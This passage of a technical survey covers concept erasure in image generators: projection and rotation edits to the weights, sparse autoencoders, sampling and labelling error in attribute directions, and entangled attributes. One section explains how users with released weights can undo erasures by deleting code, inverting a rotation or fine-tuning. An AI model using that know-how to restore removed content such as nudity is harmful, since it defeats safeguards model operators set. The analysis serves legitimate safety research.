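A retained vector has no component along r, so the added term is zero and the vector's output stays the same. For the target u, r·u equals r·r, so the output becomes W₀·u*, as intended.

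Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), W₀ is the identity matrix, and (1, 0) is the only retained concept and the only safe one. Then u* = (0.6, 0) and r = (0, 0.8), and the new matrix keeps the first number of any vector and sets the second to zero. The retained concept still gives (1, 0), while the target now gives (0.6, 0). But an unlisted concept at (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.8, 0). The guarantee covers only the listed concepts and their combinations. Zhang and colleagues argue that a short list is enough, because erasing a concept mainly affects those closest to it in meaning.

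The method was tested on ten kinds of object, such as churches, golf balls and parachutes, with one erased at a time. A classifier then checked pictures of the erased object and of the other nine.

| Model and method | Pictures in which the classifier still finds the erased object | Drop in accuracy on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 85.9% | – |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
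| Double projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points |
| FLUX, original | 90.6% | – |
| UCE | 23.9% | 2.2 points |
| Double projections | 1.0% | 0.6 points |

An edit takes 7.4 seconds, about as long as UCE. ESD, a fine-tuning method, takes 11 minutes on the same hardware and lowers the score on the other nine objects by 19.5 points.

If the guarantee held in practice, the drop would be zero. Zhang and colleagues explain that the text encoder adds information about each word's position and mixes neighbouring words together, so the vector for "church" inside a prompt differs slightly from the one on the list. In FLUX, they edited the embedding layers instead, where the position information doesn't interfere, and the drop was smaller.

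### Rotating the weights

Adding a term to a matrix changes both the length and the direction of its columns, which Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, call neurons. They argue that concepts depend on the directions much more than on the lengths. To show this, they altered the key and value matrices of a model in three ways and had it draw a cat each time:

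- Halving all the weights made almost no difference.
- Rotating the whole matrix by a small amount, so that all columns turned together, clearly changed what the model drew.
- Rotating each column independently badly damaged the picture, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the loss of the angles between columns.

Halving a column moves it by half its length. A rotation would have to turn it by 29 degrees to move it as far, so a truly small rotation changes the weights less than halving does, yet has a larger effect. This supports the claim that direction matters more than length. But the test doesn't show that "cat" has its own direction, because the rotation turns the outputs for every word, and "dog" or "church" would presumably go wrong too. The evidence is also limited to sample pictures for one concept.

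The erasure method OCE replaces the weight matrix W with P·W, where P is a rotation or reflection and so preserves lengths and angles. Let A contain the current outputs for the target and retained concepts, and let B contain the desired outputs, with a substitute concept's output in place of the target's. The P that brings P·A closest to B is U·Vᵀ, where U·Σ·Vᵀ is the singular value decomposition of B·Aᵀ. To protect concepts that nobody has listed, the calculation also includes the words from a large set of ordinary picture captions.

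A rotation can't map two different outputs to the same value, so it can't make "cat" produce exactly what "dog" produces while leaving "dog" unchanged. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the result may fall between the target and its substitute, which makes the method less suitable for replacing one thing with another.

Exact matching becomes harder when many targets each call for a different rotation. OCE then treats all the targets' outputs as one space and rotates it away from everything outside the span of the substitutes' outputs. Erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 4.3 seconds. Afterwards, a face detector recognised the erased people in 3.4% of pictures, down from 99.2%, and 100 retained celebrities in 94.4%, down from 97.5%. When Sun and colleagues matched the targets one by one instead, the figures were 7.6% and 91.4%. UCE performed badly with so many people, at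 58.7% and 76.8%. MACE, which trains additional modules, came closer to OCE's results, at 8.0% and 91.6%, but took half an hour.

These results show that OCE works well, but they don't prove that rotation is the reason, because OCE and UCE also differ in how they protect ordinary vocabulary and handle several targets at once.

### When one direction is too few

Different words can evoke the same concept through different directions. Suppose the target lies along (1, 0, 0) and a synonym along (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing the first direction reduces the synonym to (0, 0.8, 0), which still has 80% of its original length. Erasing both the target and the synonym completely requires removing both directions.

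Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, search for these further directions in the model's vocabulary. Their method, PARSE, puts every token into a prompt such as "a photo of …" and records how the prompt changes the U-Net's noise prediction. It ranks the tokens by how closely their effect matches the target's and keeps the best matches. It then uses CLIP to check sample pictures for each of these tokens, because a general word can have much the same effect as the target. If the target is "apple", this step drops "fruit", since pictures of fruit don't consistently show apples.

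The values of the remaining tokens form the erase space, and the rest of the vocabulary forms the retain space. PARSE removes from each erase direction whatever lies in the retain space, then makes the results perpendicular to each other and of length 1. With these directions as the columns of a matrix E, it changes each value v to

v′ = (I − E·Eᵀ) · v.

With a single column and nothing to retain, this is AdaVD's projection without the gate.

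Following the recipe literally would leave nothing to erase, because the value vectors of the retained tokens would almost certainly span the whole space. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while a value vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has at most 1,280 numbers. An implementation must therefore keep only some of the retained directions, and the balance between erasing and preserving depends on how many it keeps.

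PARSE also tests the edited model with textual inversion, a search for an artificial token that makes the model draw the target again. If a large enough part of that token's value lies outside both the erase space and the retain space, PARSE adds this part to E and repeats the search. Otherwise, it leaves E unchanged, even though the token still works, because removing the token would harm retained concepts.

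*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) obtains many directions at once by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The amount of each direction in the sum is called a feature. Training uses no labels, so the method matches features to concepts afterwards, by computing each feature's share of the total activation in pictures with the concept and subtracting its share in pictures without it. The result is another mean difference, with one number per feature.

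During generation, SAeUron's autoencoder splits the output of one cross-attention block into features. If a selected feature's activation a exceeds its usual level, SAeUron changes it to γ·μ·a, where μ is the feature's average activation in pictures of the concept and γ is negative. For artistic styles, γ is −1. CASteer changes a projection p to (1 − b)·p, so SAeUron's change for styles corresponds to b = 1 + μ. SAeUron also reverses the concept instead of only removing it.

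Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 kinds of object. After they erased a style, a classifier failed to recognise that style in 96.8% of pictures, but still recognised other styles 98.7% of the time and objects 98.1% of the time. These three figures average 97.9%, compared with 91.2% for the next best method. Objects were harder to erase. The erased object was gone from 84.2% of pictures, but the classifier recognised the style in only 76.8%, so erasing an object often disturbed the style. SalUn, a fine-tuning method, did better on objects, averaging 94.3% against SAeUron's 83.7%.

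The autoencoder's training data included these styles and objects, and Cywiński and Deja report lower accuracy for concepts that it did not include. This may help explain why results for nudity differ so much. Gaintseva and colleagues list 18 detections for SAeUron, the best result among the earlier methods, but in the retest by Wu and colleagues, 372 of 612 detections remained. Wu and colleagues ran each method's official code or released weights with default settings, although SAeUron has two settings that users can tune for each concept.

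In the object tests, Cywiński and Deja needed an average of only 1.9 features per object to tell the objects apart in most denoising steps. Their selection keeps only the highest-scoring features, so an object may also be spread over others. *SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that SAeUron's training without labels can spread one concept over several features, and trains its own autoencoder with labels instead.

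### Cost, reversal and access to the weights

| Method | Preparation | Extra work for each picture | How the operator undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASteer | 7 to 28 minutes per concept (SDXL) | One projection per patch, layer and step | Switch it off |
| AdaVD | Computing the values for the target's name | One gated projection per token and layer | Switch it off |
| Double projections | 7.4 seconds per edit | None | Restore the old weights |
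| OCE | 4.3 seconds for 100 celebrities | None | Reverse the rotation or restore the old weights |
| PARSE | Indexing the vocabulary once, then a search per concept | None once the projection is in the weights | Restore the old weights |
| SAeUron | Training an autoencoder, then scoring its features | About 10% more time | Switch it off |

SAeUron takes by far the most resources to prepare, although the finished autoencoders occupy only 0.2 GB. Its training set has 81,600 prompts, with 50 denoising steps per prompt and 256 patches per step, or about a billion activation vectors for each autoencoder. Storing all of them would take about 2.7 terabytes. That preparation is easier to justify for someone who expects many removal requests, because the same autoencoder works for every concept it has learned.

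A company that runs the model on its own servers benefits from being able to switch an erasure off, because it can apply different erasures for different customers or withdraw one that turns out to be too broad. Wu and colleagues point out that edits are harder to undo or combine once they are in the weights.

If the company releases the weights, the same property becomes a weakness, because a user can remove CASteer, AdaVD or SAeUron by deleting a few lines of code. Edits to the weights can't be removed that way, but the formulas show that some of them can be reversed. Anyone who knows P can exactly reverse OCE's rotation. Building CASteer into the weights with b = 2 is just as reversible, because mirroring a vector twice restores it. With b = 1, the edit removes the component along f, and no calculation on the edited matrix can recover it.

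A double projection can be reversed if the substitute u* has any component along r, because someone who knows u, u* and the list of retained concepts can then calculate the original matrix. The edit is irreversible if u* lies entirely within the space of the retained concepts, as in the example above, so a substitute of this kind is the safest choice.

Even then, the edit removes only one direction from each matrix, and a user could try to restore it by fine-tuning the model on pictures of the target. This might not take many pictures, since Mandal and Gottwald's erased VAEs relearned male faces from 20 examples. For Stable Diffusion and FLUX, it is easier to download the original weights, which are available to anyone.

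## How many images are needed, and how wrong can the direction be?

The direction is estimated from a limited number of pictures, which people or classifiers sometimes mislabel, but all of these erasure methods treat it as known. The random error from a small sample shrinks as more pictures are added, but some labelling mistakes cause an error that more pictures will not remove.

### The error from a limited sample

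In the idealised GAN used earlier, where each code consists of d independent numbers with variance 1, the true averages of the positive and negative codes differ by D·n, where D is the size of the gap. The average of N₊ positive samples has a random error with variance 1/N₊ in each of the d numbers. For the average of N₋ negative samples, the variance is 1/N₋. Subtracting one average from the other adds the two variances, so the squared length of the total error is about d·(1/N₊ + 1/N₋).

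In a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost all of a random error lies at right angles to n. The true gap and the error therefore form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, with the estimate as its long side. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is about

cosine = D / √(D² + d·(1/N₊ + 1/N₋)).

A cosine of 1 means that the estimate is perfect, and 0 means that it has nothing to do with the attribute.

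Moon and colleagues found glasses in 6.16% of the faces their StyleGAN generated. For an attribute found in 6% of pictures, D is about 2.11, and a sample of 500 pictures contains about 30 positives and 470 negatives. With d = 512, the squared length of the error is 512 × (1/30 + 1/470) = 18.2. The cosine is 2.11 / √(4.46 + 18.16) = 0.44, which corresponds to an angle of 64 degrees. The table lists results for larger samples and fewer dimensions.

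| Pictures labelled | Positive samples | Cosine, 512 dimensions | Cosine, 100 dimensions | Cosine, 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 5,000 | 300 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 50,000 | 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

In 512 dimensions, a cosine of 0.9 takes about 8,700 pictures, and 0.95 takes about 19,000.

An estimate with a cosine of 0.44 is still somewhat useful. Lowering the true projection by 1 requires moving the code 2.25 units along the estimate, which also moves it 2.0 units perpendicular to the true direction. But this perpendicular movement is spread at random over 511 dimensions, so the projection onto any one unrelated direction typically changes by only 0.09. The face will change in many small ways, with no single unwanted attribute standing out.

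### Why real spaces can need fewer pictures

The calculation assumes that codes vary equally in all directions, which is true of Z but not of W or of a diffusion model's activations. When they vary unequally, d in the formula becomes roughly the total variance of the codes divided by their variance along the attribute's direction. The estimate then converges to S·n instead of n, so the cosine is measured against S·n. In StyleGAN2's W, where 100 principal components describe most of a picture's appearance, this effective d may be well below 512 for a conspicuous attribute, though it can exceed 512 for an attribute along which the codes hardly vary.

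The user study by Moon and colleagues is consistent with this, because removing most of the glasses with only 500 labelled faces would be surprising if the directions in W had been 64 degrees off. The smiling direction in h-space is also consistent with it, because that direction stabilized after a few examples.

The most detailed measurements come from language models. For each of 36 sets of paired examples, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computed a mean difference from 500 pairs and compared it with mean differences from random subsets, repeating each draw 25 times. For most sets, 100 pairs gave a cosine above 0.9 and 150 pairs gave one above 0.95. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which inflates the agreement a little. After correcting for this overlap, a measured cosine of 0.9 corresponds to about 0.87 with the true direction.

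The model was Llama 2-7B-Chat, whose activations have 4,096 numbers. The idealised formula would give only 0.17 for two unrelated groups of 100 samples and an attribute that half of all samples show. The difference is partly because both members of a pair contained the same question and differed only in the answer, so most of the irrelevant variation cancelled. Gaintseva and colleagues use the same method in diffusion models, where both prompts in a pair, such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco", start from the same noise. If pairing removes four-fifths of the variance in the differences, 50 pairs estimate the direction as accurately as 250 unrelated ones.

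### Rare attributes and targeted sampling

For a rare attribute, the number of positive samples matters far more than the total. In the example with 500 pictures, the 30 positives cause 94% of the squared error. Even with unlimited negatives, the cosine would rise only from 0.44 to 0.46.

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied directions for concepts such as "striped" in image classifiers. They kept the positive examples fixed and drew N random pictures for comparison. For the mean difference, the variance between repeated draws is the total variance of the activations divided by N, so doubling N halves that variance. In experiments with N between 10 and 300, the variance fell at roughly this rate for images, text, tables and models that combine images with text. Because the positive examples never changed, the experiments don't measure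 the error from having too few of them.

In their comparison of estimators on tabular data, the mean difference gave the most stable direction for a given amount of computing time, ahead of logistic regression and a support vector machine. Principal component analysis is a riskier substitute. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that if every pair differs by the same vector, the mean difference recovers that vector, but the differences have no variance, so their first principal component is undefined.

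An attribute found in 0.1% of pictures has a wider gap, with D about 3.4, because its positive codes lie further out. But the wider gap doesn't make up for the lack of positives. A sample of 50,000 pictures contains only 50 positives and gives a cosine of 0.72, compared with 0.98 for the attribute found in 6% of pictures.

A text-to-image model avoids this problem because a prompt can produce any number of positives. With the same gap of 2.11, 250 positives and 250 negatives give a cosine of 0.72, which would otherwise take about 2,200 random pictures. However, the direction also picks up whatever else the word in the prompt adds to the picture.

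A GAN has no prompt, but generating images takes little compute and a classifier can sort them. InterFaceGAN used this method to obtain 10,000 examples with the attribute and 10,000 without. StyleSpace needs only 10 to 30 examples because it searches for single channels instead of estimating a whole vector. Making extra positives by pushing codes along a first rough estimate of the direction is a shortcut to avoid, because the average of those codes would contain the rough estimate, including its errors.

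### Random labelling mistakes

Random mistakes shorten the mean difference but, as explained earlier, don't turn it. To see how much shorter it becomes, suppose that a share k₊ of the pictures in the positive group are really negatives, and a share k₋ of those in the negative group are really positives. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) describes this as a mutual contamination model. If the misplaced pictures are typical of the kind they really belong to, subtracting the averages gives

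m′ = (1 − k₊ − k₋) · m.

For a rare attribute, sorting errors can shorten the mean difference much more than the error rate suggests. Suppose someone sorts 5,000 faces, 300 of them with glasses, and gets 5% of each kind wrong. The positive group then contains 285 faces with glasses and 235 without, so 45% of it is wrong. The mean difference shrinks from 2.11 to 1.15. The random error from sampling doesn't shrink in proportion, so the cosine falls from 0.84 to 0.74. It takes about 10,000 pictures to get back to 0.84.

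Overlooking half of the faces with glasses harms the direction about as much as adding an equal number of faces without them to the positive group. With 500 pictures, the cosine falls from 0.44 to 0.33 in one case and 0.32 in the other. Someone who is unsure about a face can leave it out of both groups.

Faces wrongly included in the positive group also lower the halfway threshold that Moon and colleagues use. In the example, with a perfect direction, getting 5% of labels wrong lowers the threshold from 0.93 to 0.46 and raises the share of random codes above it from 18% to 32%. Labeling errors can therefore nearly double the number of pictures that the erasure alters, even when they don't change the direction.

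Random labelling mistakes affect the mean difference less than they affect some classifiers. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) illustrates this with an artificial data set of three distinct points. With 40% of the labels flipped, a classifier based on the label-weighted average made no errors, while one trained with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, got 42% of the test cases wrong on average. The example was designed to be hard for classifiers trained with the hinge loss. The paper also shows that a support vector machine with strong enough regularisation gives the same solution as the average.

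### Systematic mistakes

Mistakes that depend on another trait turn the direction. Suppose that 20% of the positive group consists of faces without glasses whose dark eye shadows misled the labeller. Let u be the direction for eye shadow, at right angles to n, and suppose these faces project 2 units along it on average. The mean difference becomes

m′ = 0.8 × 2.11 · n + 0.2 × 2 · u = 1.69 · n + 0.4 · u.

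Its cosine with n is 0.97, close to the 0.98 that sampling error alone gives with 50,000 pictures. But lowering the projection onto n by 1 now also lowers the projection onto u by 0.24, whereas sampling error would typically change it by 0.009, because that error is spread over hundreds of directions. A high cosine therefore doesn't guarantee that an edit will leave another attribute unchanged.

Labelling more pictures in the same way only makes the estimate of m′ more precise. White's "blurry" labels had the same weakness. An automatic classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes throughout the set, and Li and colleagues give sensitivity to the classifier's performance as one reason for learning directions without one.

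### How well does a direction recognise the attribute?

Moon and colleagues tested their directions by checking how well the projection alone ranks generated pictures. They judged the rankings against the same classifier that measures the target feature ratio, so its errors affect both results. They measured the values in the table's ROC-AUC and final columns. The two columns in between extend the earlier estimate for ProgGAN's fringes to all eight cases, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

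| Model and attribute | ROC-AUC | Positives that the test misses | Target feature ratio if all of those survive | Ratio measured after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, thick strokes | 0.908 | 17% | 1.6% | 0.97% |
| VAE, slant | 0.936 | 14% | 1.3% | 0.91% |
| DCGAN, thick strokes | 0.853 | 23% | 2.1% | 1.35% |
| DCGAN, slant | 0.858 | 22% | 2.4% | 1.25% |
| VDVAE, fringe | 0.840 | 24% | 0.8% | 0.28% |
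| VDVAE, beard | 0.834 | 25% | 1.8% | 2.41% |
| ProgGAN, fringe | 0.891 | 19% | 1.3% | 0.42% |
| ProgGAN, beard | 0.806 | 27% | 0.8% | 1.01% |

Beards in ProgGAN have the lowest score. Out of 10,000 random codes, 302 give a face with a beard. The test misses about 82 of these, so training preserves those beards. The test also flags about 2,600 of the 9,698 codes that give beardless faces, so only one flagged code in 13 needs changing. If the threshold were raised until the test flagged just 5% of the beardless faces, the test would miss two-thirds of the beards.

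In six of the eight cases, fewer pictures show the attribute after erasure than the missed codes alone would produce, probably because retraining weakens the attribute in general, as suggested earlier for ProgGAN's fringes. The two exceptions are the beards, which also have the two lowest scores. This is expected if poor recognition limits erasure, but eight results from single training runs are weak evidence.

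Labelling more faces would probably not raise these scores to 1. With 5,000 labelled pictures, the idealised calculation predicts cosines of 0.85 for fringes and 0.78 for beards in ProgGAN, and ROC-AUCs of about 0.95 and 0.94. The measured ROC-AUCs are lower, at 0.891 and 0.806. The rest of the shortfall from 1 presumably comes from classifier errors and from attributes that no flat boundary separates cleanly.

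Steering a diffusion model involves a similar test on every patch of the picture. When Wu and colleagues used CASteer's direction for the character Sonic, the method's default threshold missed 21% of the activations from pictures of Sonic and wrongly caught 65% of those from pictures of Snoopy. They attribute these errors to components that the two characters' directions share, which a larger sample wouldn't remove.

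### Do different seeds, prompts, layers and steps agree?

*CircuitSteer* (2026) compares directions found from different random draws of examples in the language model Gemma-2-2B, building each direction from the features of sparse autoencoders. Directions from two draws had an average cosine of 0.90 for toxic text and 0.97 for flattery of the user. If the draws were independent, each direction's cosine with the true one would be about the square root of these values, or 0.95 and 0.98. However, the draws came from the same fixed pools, so some examples may have appeared in both. The sets of connections between features that the method selected overlapped much less, by 77% for toxic text and 58% for flattery, but averaging over many features hid most of that difference.

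For diffusion models, Gaintseva and colleagues recomputed the Snoopy direction three times for each sample size, with different seeds and no prompts in common. Erasure worked about equally well each time, and using more than 50 pairs brought little improvement. They compared CLIP scores and FIDs, not the angles between the directions, so the three directions could differ in ways that don't affect Snoopy. For SDXL, they computed all directions with a single seed, so adding prompts can't average out anything peculiar to that starting noise.

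The *SCALEX* comparison of gender prompts showed that changing the wording can matter more than changing the seed. The point during denoising when a concept takes hold seems less sensitive to wording. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) measured this timing with five equivalent wordings for each of three groups of concepts. The wording shifted the measured values slightly but left the overall timing the same. The study didn't compare latent directions.

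Directions differ more between layers. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which the same concept had different directions in different layers of a classifier, and the direction could depend on where in the picture the concept appeared. Other work they cite found low cosine similarity between directions for the same concept when the example pictures came from different collections. A direction is therefore specific to the layer where it was measured, and averaging over layers can't reduce the error.

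It is less clear whether each denoising step needs its own direction. Some of the methods described earlier use the same direction at every step, but Wu and colleagues found that the overlap between a target's direction and those of retained concepts varies across both steps and layers. A single direction can work well enough for erasure even if its side effects vary during generation.

### Practical checks

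The cheapest check is to split the labelled pictures at random into two halves, with the same share of positives in each, and compute a direction from each half. If r is the cosine between the two directions, the direction from the full sample has a cosine with the true one of about

√(2r / (1 + r)).

An r of 0.55 corresponds to 0.84, and an r of 0.11 to 0.44, the values for 5,000 and 500 pictures in the 512-dimensional example. Averaging r over several random splits makes it more reliable. With paired prompts, one can also compute the cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, sets of examples with higher average cosines needed fewer pairs to give a stable direction, and steering with it had stronger, more consistent effects.

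A direction's ability to recognize the attribute must be tested on pictures that were not used to compute it. With 500 pictures, 30 of them positive, in 512 dimensions, the two groups' average projections onto the estimated direction are 4.8 apart for the pictures used to compute it, but only 0.9 apart for new ones. Randomly assigned labels would still produce a gap of 4.3 in the original sample, because the estimate fits chance features of the 30 pictures labeled positive.

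The same bias affects a threshold computed from the original sample. In this example, the halfway point would be 2.1, but new codes with glasses project to only 0.9 on average, so the test would miss about nine in ten of them. Computing the direction from one half of the sample and the threshold from the other avoids this bias.

An estimated direction should also do better than chance. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 0.04, so even 0.2 would be clear evidence of a signal. If the codes vary more in some directions than in others, a fairer comparison is to shuffle the labels and recompute the mean difference many times, because the shuffled directions then follow the natural spread of the codes, as the real one does. These comparisons can also test whether the direction changes the pictures as well as sorting them, by moving the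 same codes equally far along the real and shuffled directions and counting how often the attribute disappears.

None of these checks will reveal the eye-shadow mistake, because it is present in both halves of the sample and in the held-out pictures, and shuffling the labels removes it only from the shuffled comparison. Finding it requires a second set of labels with different weaknesses, such as ones from another person, another classifier or a differently worded prompt. If the two halves of each set give similar directions but the two sets give clearly different ones, the difference comes from the labels, not from sample size.

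## Why does the direction for one attribute carry others with it?

After thirteen people had each labelled 500 generated faces for Moon and colleagues, each received a StyleGAN altered to erase glasses, using a direction derived from their own labels. They compared ten pairs of pictures made by the original and altered generators from the same latent codes, and reported how many features had changed besides the glasses. On average, they saw no other change in 45% of pairs, one or two in 43%, and more than two in 12%. Picture quality hardly suffered, and in 50 comparisons of random pictures the participants preferred the original generator about 15 times, preferred the altered one equally often, and otherwise saw little difference.

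Moon and colleagues attribute the side effects to the training photographs. People who wear glasses in FFHQ are more often elderly, so the direction for glasses also contains age. This is plausible, but the participants reported only how many features had changed, not which ones. Some changes may also come from the retraining. The researchers generated the pairs at random, and if they didn't select codes for glasses, most of the faces had no glasses to remove, so the altered generator was supposed to leave those faces unchanged.

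Diffusion models also show this kind of side effect. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that attributes of an erased object often appear on retained ones. In one example, "large" moved from an erased couch to a doughnut.

### Overlapping directions and unbalanced samples

A direction for glasses can also change age because the generator uses overlapping directions for the two attributes, or because the attributes are more strongly correlated in the collected pictures than in the generator. The toy latent space illustrates the difference between these causes. Suppose both numbers in a code follow the standard normal distribution, and a face wears glasses when its code's projection onto n = (0.6, 0.8) is positive.

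Suppose that age depends only on the first number, so that its direction is (1, 0). The cosine between this direction and the glasses direction, n = (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6. A very large random sample gives a mean difference of 1.6·n = (0.96, 1.28), which points exactly along n. Moving a code along n to lower its glasses projection by 1 changes the code by (−0.6, −0.8), so its age falls by 0.6. The estimated direction is correct, so more random samples would not remove this change in age.

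Now suppose instead that age depends on (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to n. In random codes, age and glasses are then unrelated. But someone picks the pictures so that 80% of the faces with glasses are older than average, compared with 30% of the faces without. Older faces average 0.8 along the age direction and younger ones −0.8, so the positive group averages 0.48 and the negative group −0.32. The mean difference becomes

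m = 1.6 · (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 · (0.8, −0.6) = (1.6, 0.8).

Lowering the glasses projection by 1 along m also lowers age by 0.5. Choosing equal shares of older and younger faces for both groups would remove the age term and restore n. Balancing the ages would change the direction in the first example too, but n was already right there, so the new direction would avoid changing age rather than correct an error.

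In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) deliberately correlated two attributes. They printed a timestamp on 40% of CelebA's photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others. They then added a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and to a tenth of those without. After training an image classifier on these photographs, they computed a direction for the timestamp by fitting the activations to the timestamp labels. For yes-or-no labels, this gives half the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The direction also responded to the box. Subtracting it from the activations made the classifier slightly better on pictures that all had timestamps, but much worse on clean ones.

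Timestamps and white boxes have nothing in common except that they often appear together, so the link must come from the data. However, the classifier had learned from the same photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the link was in the network and how much was only in the sample. Erogullari and colleagues give another example from a diffusion autoencoder, a diffusion model with an encoder that turns each picture into a code. Adding the model's "necktie" direction to a face also added a moustache and eyeglasses.

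### Two tables that agree

For PGGAN, Shen and colleagues measured how much the directions overlap and how strongly the attributes correlate in 500,000 generated faces. A positive score means the face is older, male, wearing glasses, smiling or turned to the right, depending on the attribute.

| Pair of attributes | Cosine between the directions | Correlation among generated faces |
|---|---|---|
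| Glasses and gender | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Pose and age | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The two columns should agree if the codes follow the standard bell curve and each attribute's score is proportional to a projection. Write the scores as s₁ = λ₁·(n₁·z) and s₂ = λ₂·(n₂·z), where n₁ and n₂ have length 1 and the λs are positive. Multiplying the two projections gives a sum of terms, each containing two numbers from z. If these are two different entries of z, their product averages 0, because the entries are independent. If they are the same entry, the product is a square and averages 1. What remains is the dot product of the two directions:

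covariance of s₁ and s₂ = λ₁ · λ₂ · (n₁·n₂).

The same calculation gives s₁ a standard deviation of λ₁ and s₂ a standard deviation of λ₂. Dividing the covariance by both leaves

correlation = n₁·n₂,

which is the cosine of the angle between the directions.

In Z, a link between two attributes in random pictures is therefore equivalent to an overlap between their directions. With a cosine of 0.38 between the directions for glasses and age, and glasses on 5% of faces, about 80% of the faces with glasses in a random sample would be older than average. That sample would represent the generator correctly, even though it looks unbalanced. The collection method would be suspect only if the link were stronger in the collected pictures than in unselected ones.

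The measured correlations are slightly lower than the cosines, as expected if the scores contain some unrelated noise. There can't be much, because if each score had a correlation of only 0.8 with its projection and the rest were unrelated noise, the correlation between glasses and gender would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.33 instead of 0.47. So the parts of the scores that a flat boundary misses must also be correlated. The same network supplied all the scores, so if glasses wrongly raise its age scores, both columns will be too high, and their agreement won't reveal the mistake.

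Changing one attribute can affect a second more than changing the second affects the first, even though the cosine between their directions is the same either way. When Shen and colleagues added glasses to PGGAN's faces, the age score rose a lot, while making faces older barely changed the glasses score. Part of the reason may be that glasses are rare. Suppose that half of all faces count as old and 5% wear glasses. Moving every code one unit along the glasses direction raises its age projection by 0.38, the cosine between the two directions, which increases the share of old faces from 50% to 65%. Moving every code one unit along the age direction raises its glasses projection by the same amount, but the share with glasses rises only from 5% to 10%. This asymmetry is unfortunate because erasure often targets rare attributes.

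### Why a generator learns overlapping directions

Shen and colleagues also scored the photographs in CelebA-HQ, on which PGGAN was trained, and found correlations close to those among the generated faces. By the formula above, a generator with bell-curve codes and linear scores can reproduce a correlation of 0.47 between two attributes only if the cosine between their directions is also 0.47. If the directions for gender and glasses were perpendicular, it would generate too many women with glasses, and the discriminator could learn to use that excess to tell generated faces from photographs.

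*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version that doesn't assume linear scores. If attributes are correlated in the training data but the numbers in the code are independent, a model that fits the data perfectly can't give each attribute its own number. More training therefore doesn't remove the entanglement, because an untangled model would fit the data less well.

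They tested this with VAEs trained on simple rendered scenes, in which they could set the correlation between an object's size and the viewing angle. Their entanglement score for this pair was 0.08 without correlation and 0.38 at the strongest correlation, while the typical score for other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was much smaller in two other data sets. One of the strongly entangled models could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in its training data. By analogy, a face generator with overlapping directions may be able to draw a young person with glasses, even if it rarely does.

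This argument doesn't apply to StyleGAN's W space, because the numbers in its codes don't have to be independent. Shen and colleagues found that almost all directions in W were close to perpendicular, but the attributes were correlated in the pictures. When codes have the covariance matrix S, the covariance of their projections onto n₁ and n₂ is n₁·(S·n₂), which can be nonzero even if the two directions are perpendicular. In the earlier example, where the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, the projections onto (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a correlation of 0.58.

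This matters for the user study because Moon and colleagues computed their mean differences in W, where the mean difference points along S·n and so can include age even if the directions for age and glasses are perpendicular. But uneven spread can't fully explain the problem. When Shen and colleagues moved codes in W along the age direction itself, which was nearly perpendicular to the glasses direction, the older faces still gained glasses. They suggest that StyleGAN learned an age direction that includes glasses. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't guarantee that two attributes will change separately, and correcting the direction by projection would subtract almost nothing.

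### The same problem in diffusion models

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) measures overlap between kinds of object instead of between facial attributes. It uses the cross-attention activations at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and treats each concept as a region rather than a direction. The overlap κ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. The estimates are 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

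Suppose that after an erasure no prompt produces the target with a probability above ε. Under two assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that the activations for other concepts must then shift by an average of at least

κ · (1 − ε) / L,

where L limits how quickly the chance of drawing a concept can change as the activations shift. For the same ε and L, the minimum for dogs is 3.3 times the minimum for castles. The assumption most open to doubt is that an erasure must move every activation in the target's region, including any that a prompt for a donkey produces there. An edit that could distinguish donkeys from horses by information elsewhere in the network might avoid this.

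None of the thirteen tested methods both erased its target thoroughly and preserved related concepts well. STEREO, a fine-tuning method, almost completely erased its targets, even for prompts that only hint at them, such as "a jockey at the racetrack". But its score for preserving related concepts averaged 18 out of 100, ranging from 2 for dogs to 32 for castles. SEOT, which changes the encoded prompt, scored 85 for preservation, but 24.5% of indirect prompts still produced the target.

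The overlap can arise outside the text encoding. In SDXL, nine of ten concepts already overlap in the encoded prompts. But one of FLUX's text encoders shows no measurable overlap for the five targets tested, and erasure in FLUX still damages related concepts more than unrelated ones.

### What labels can and can't identify

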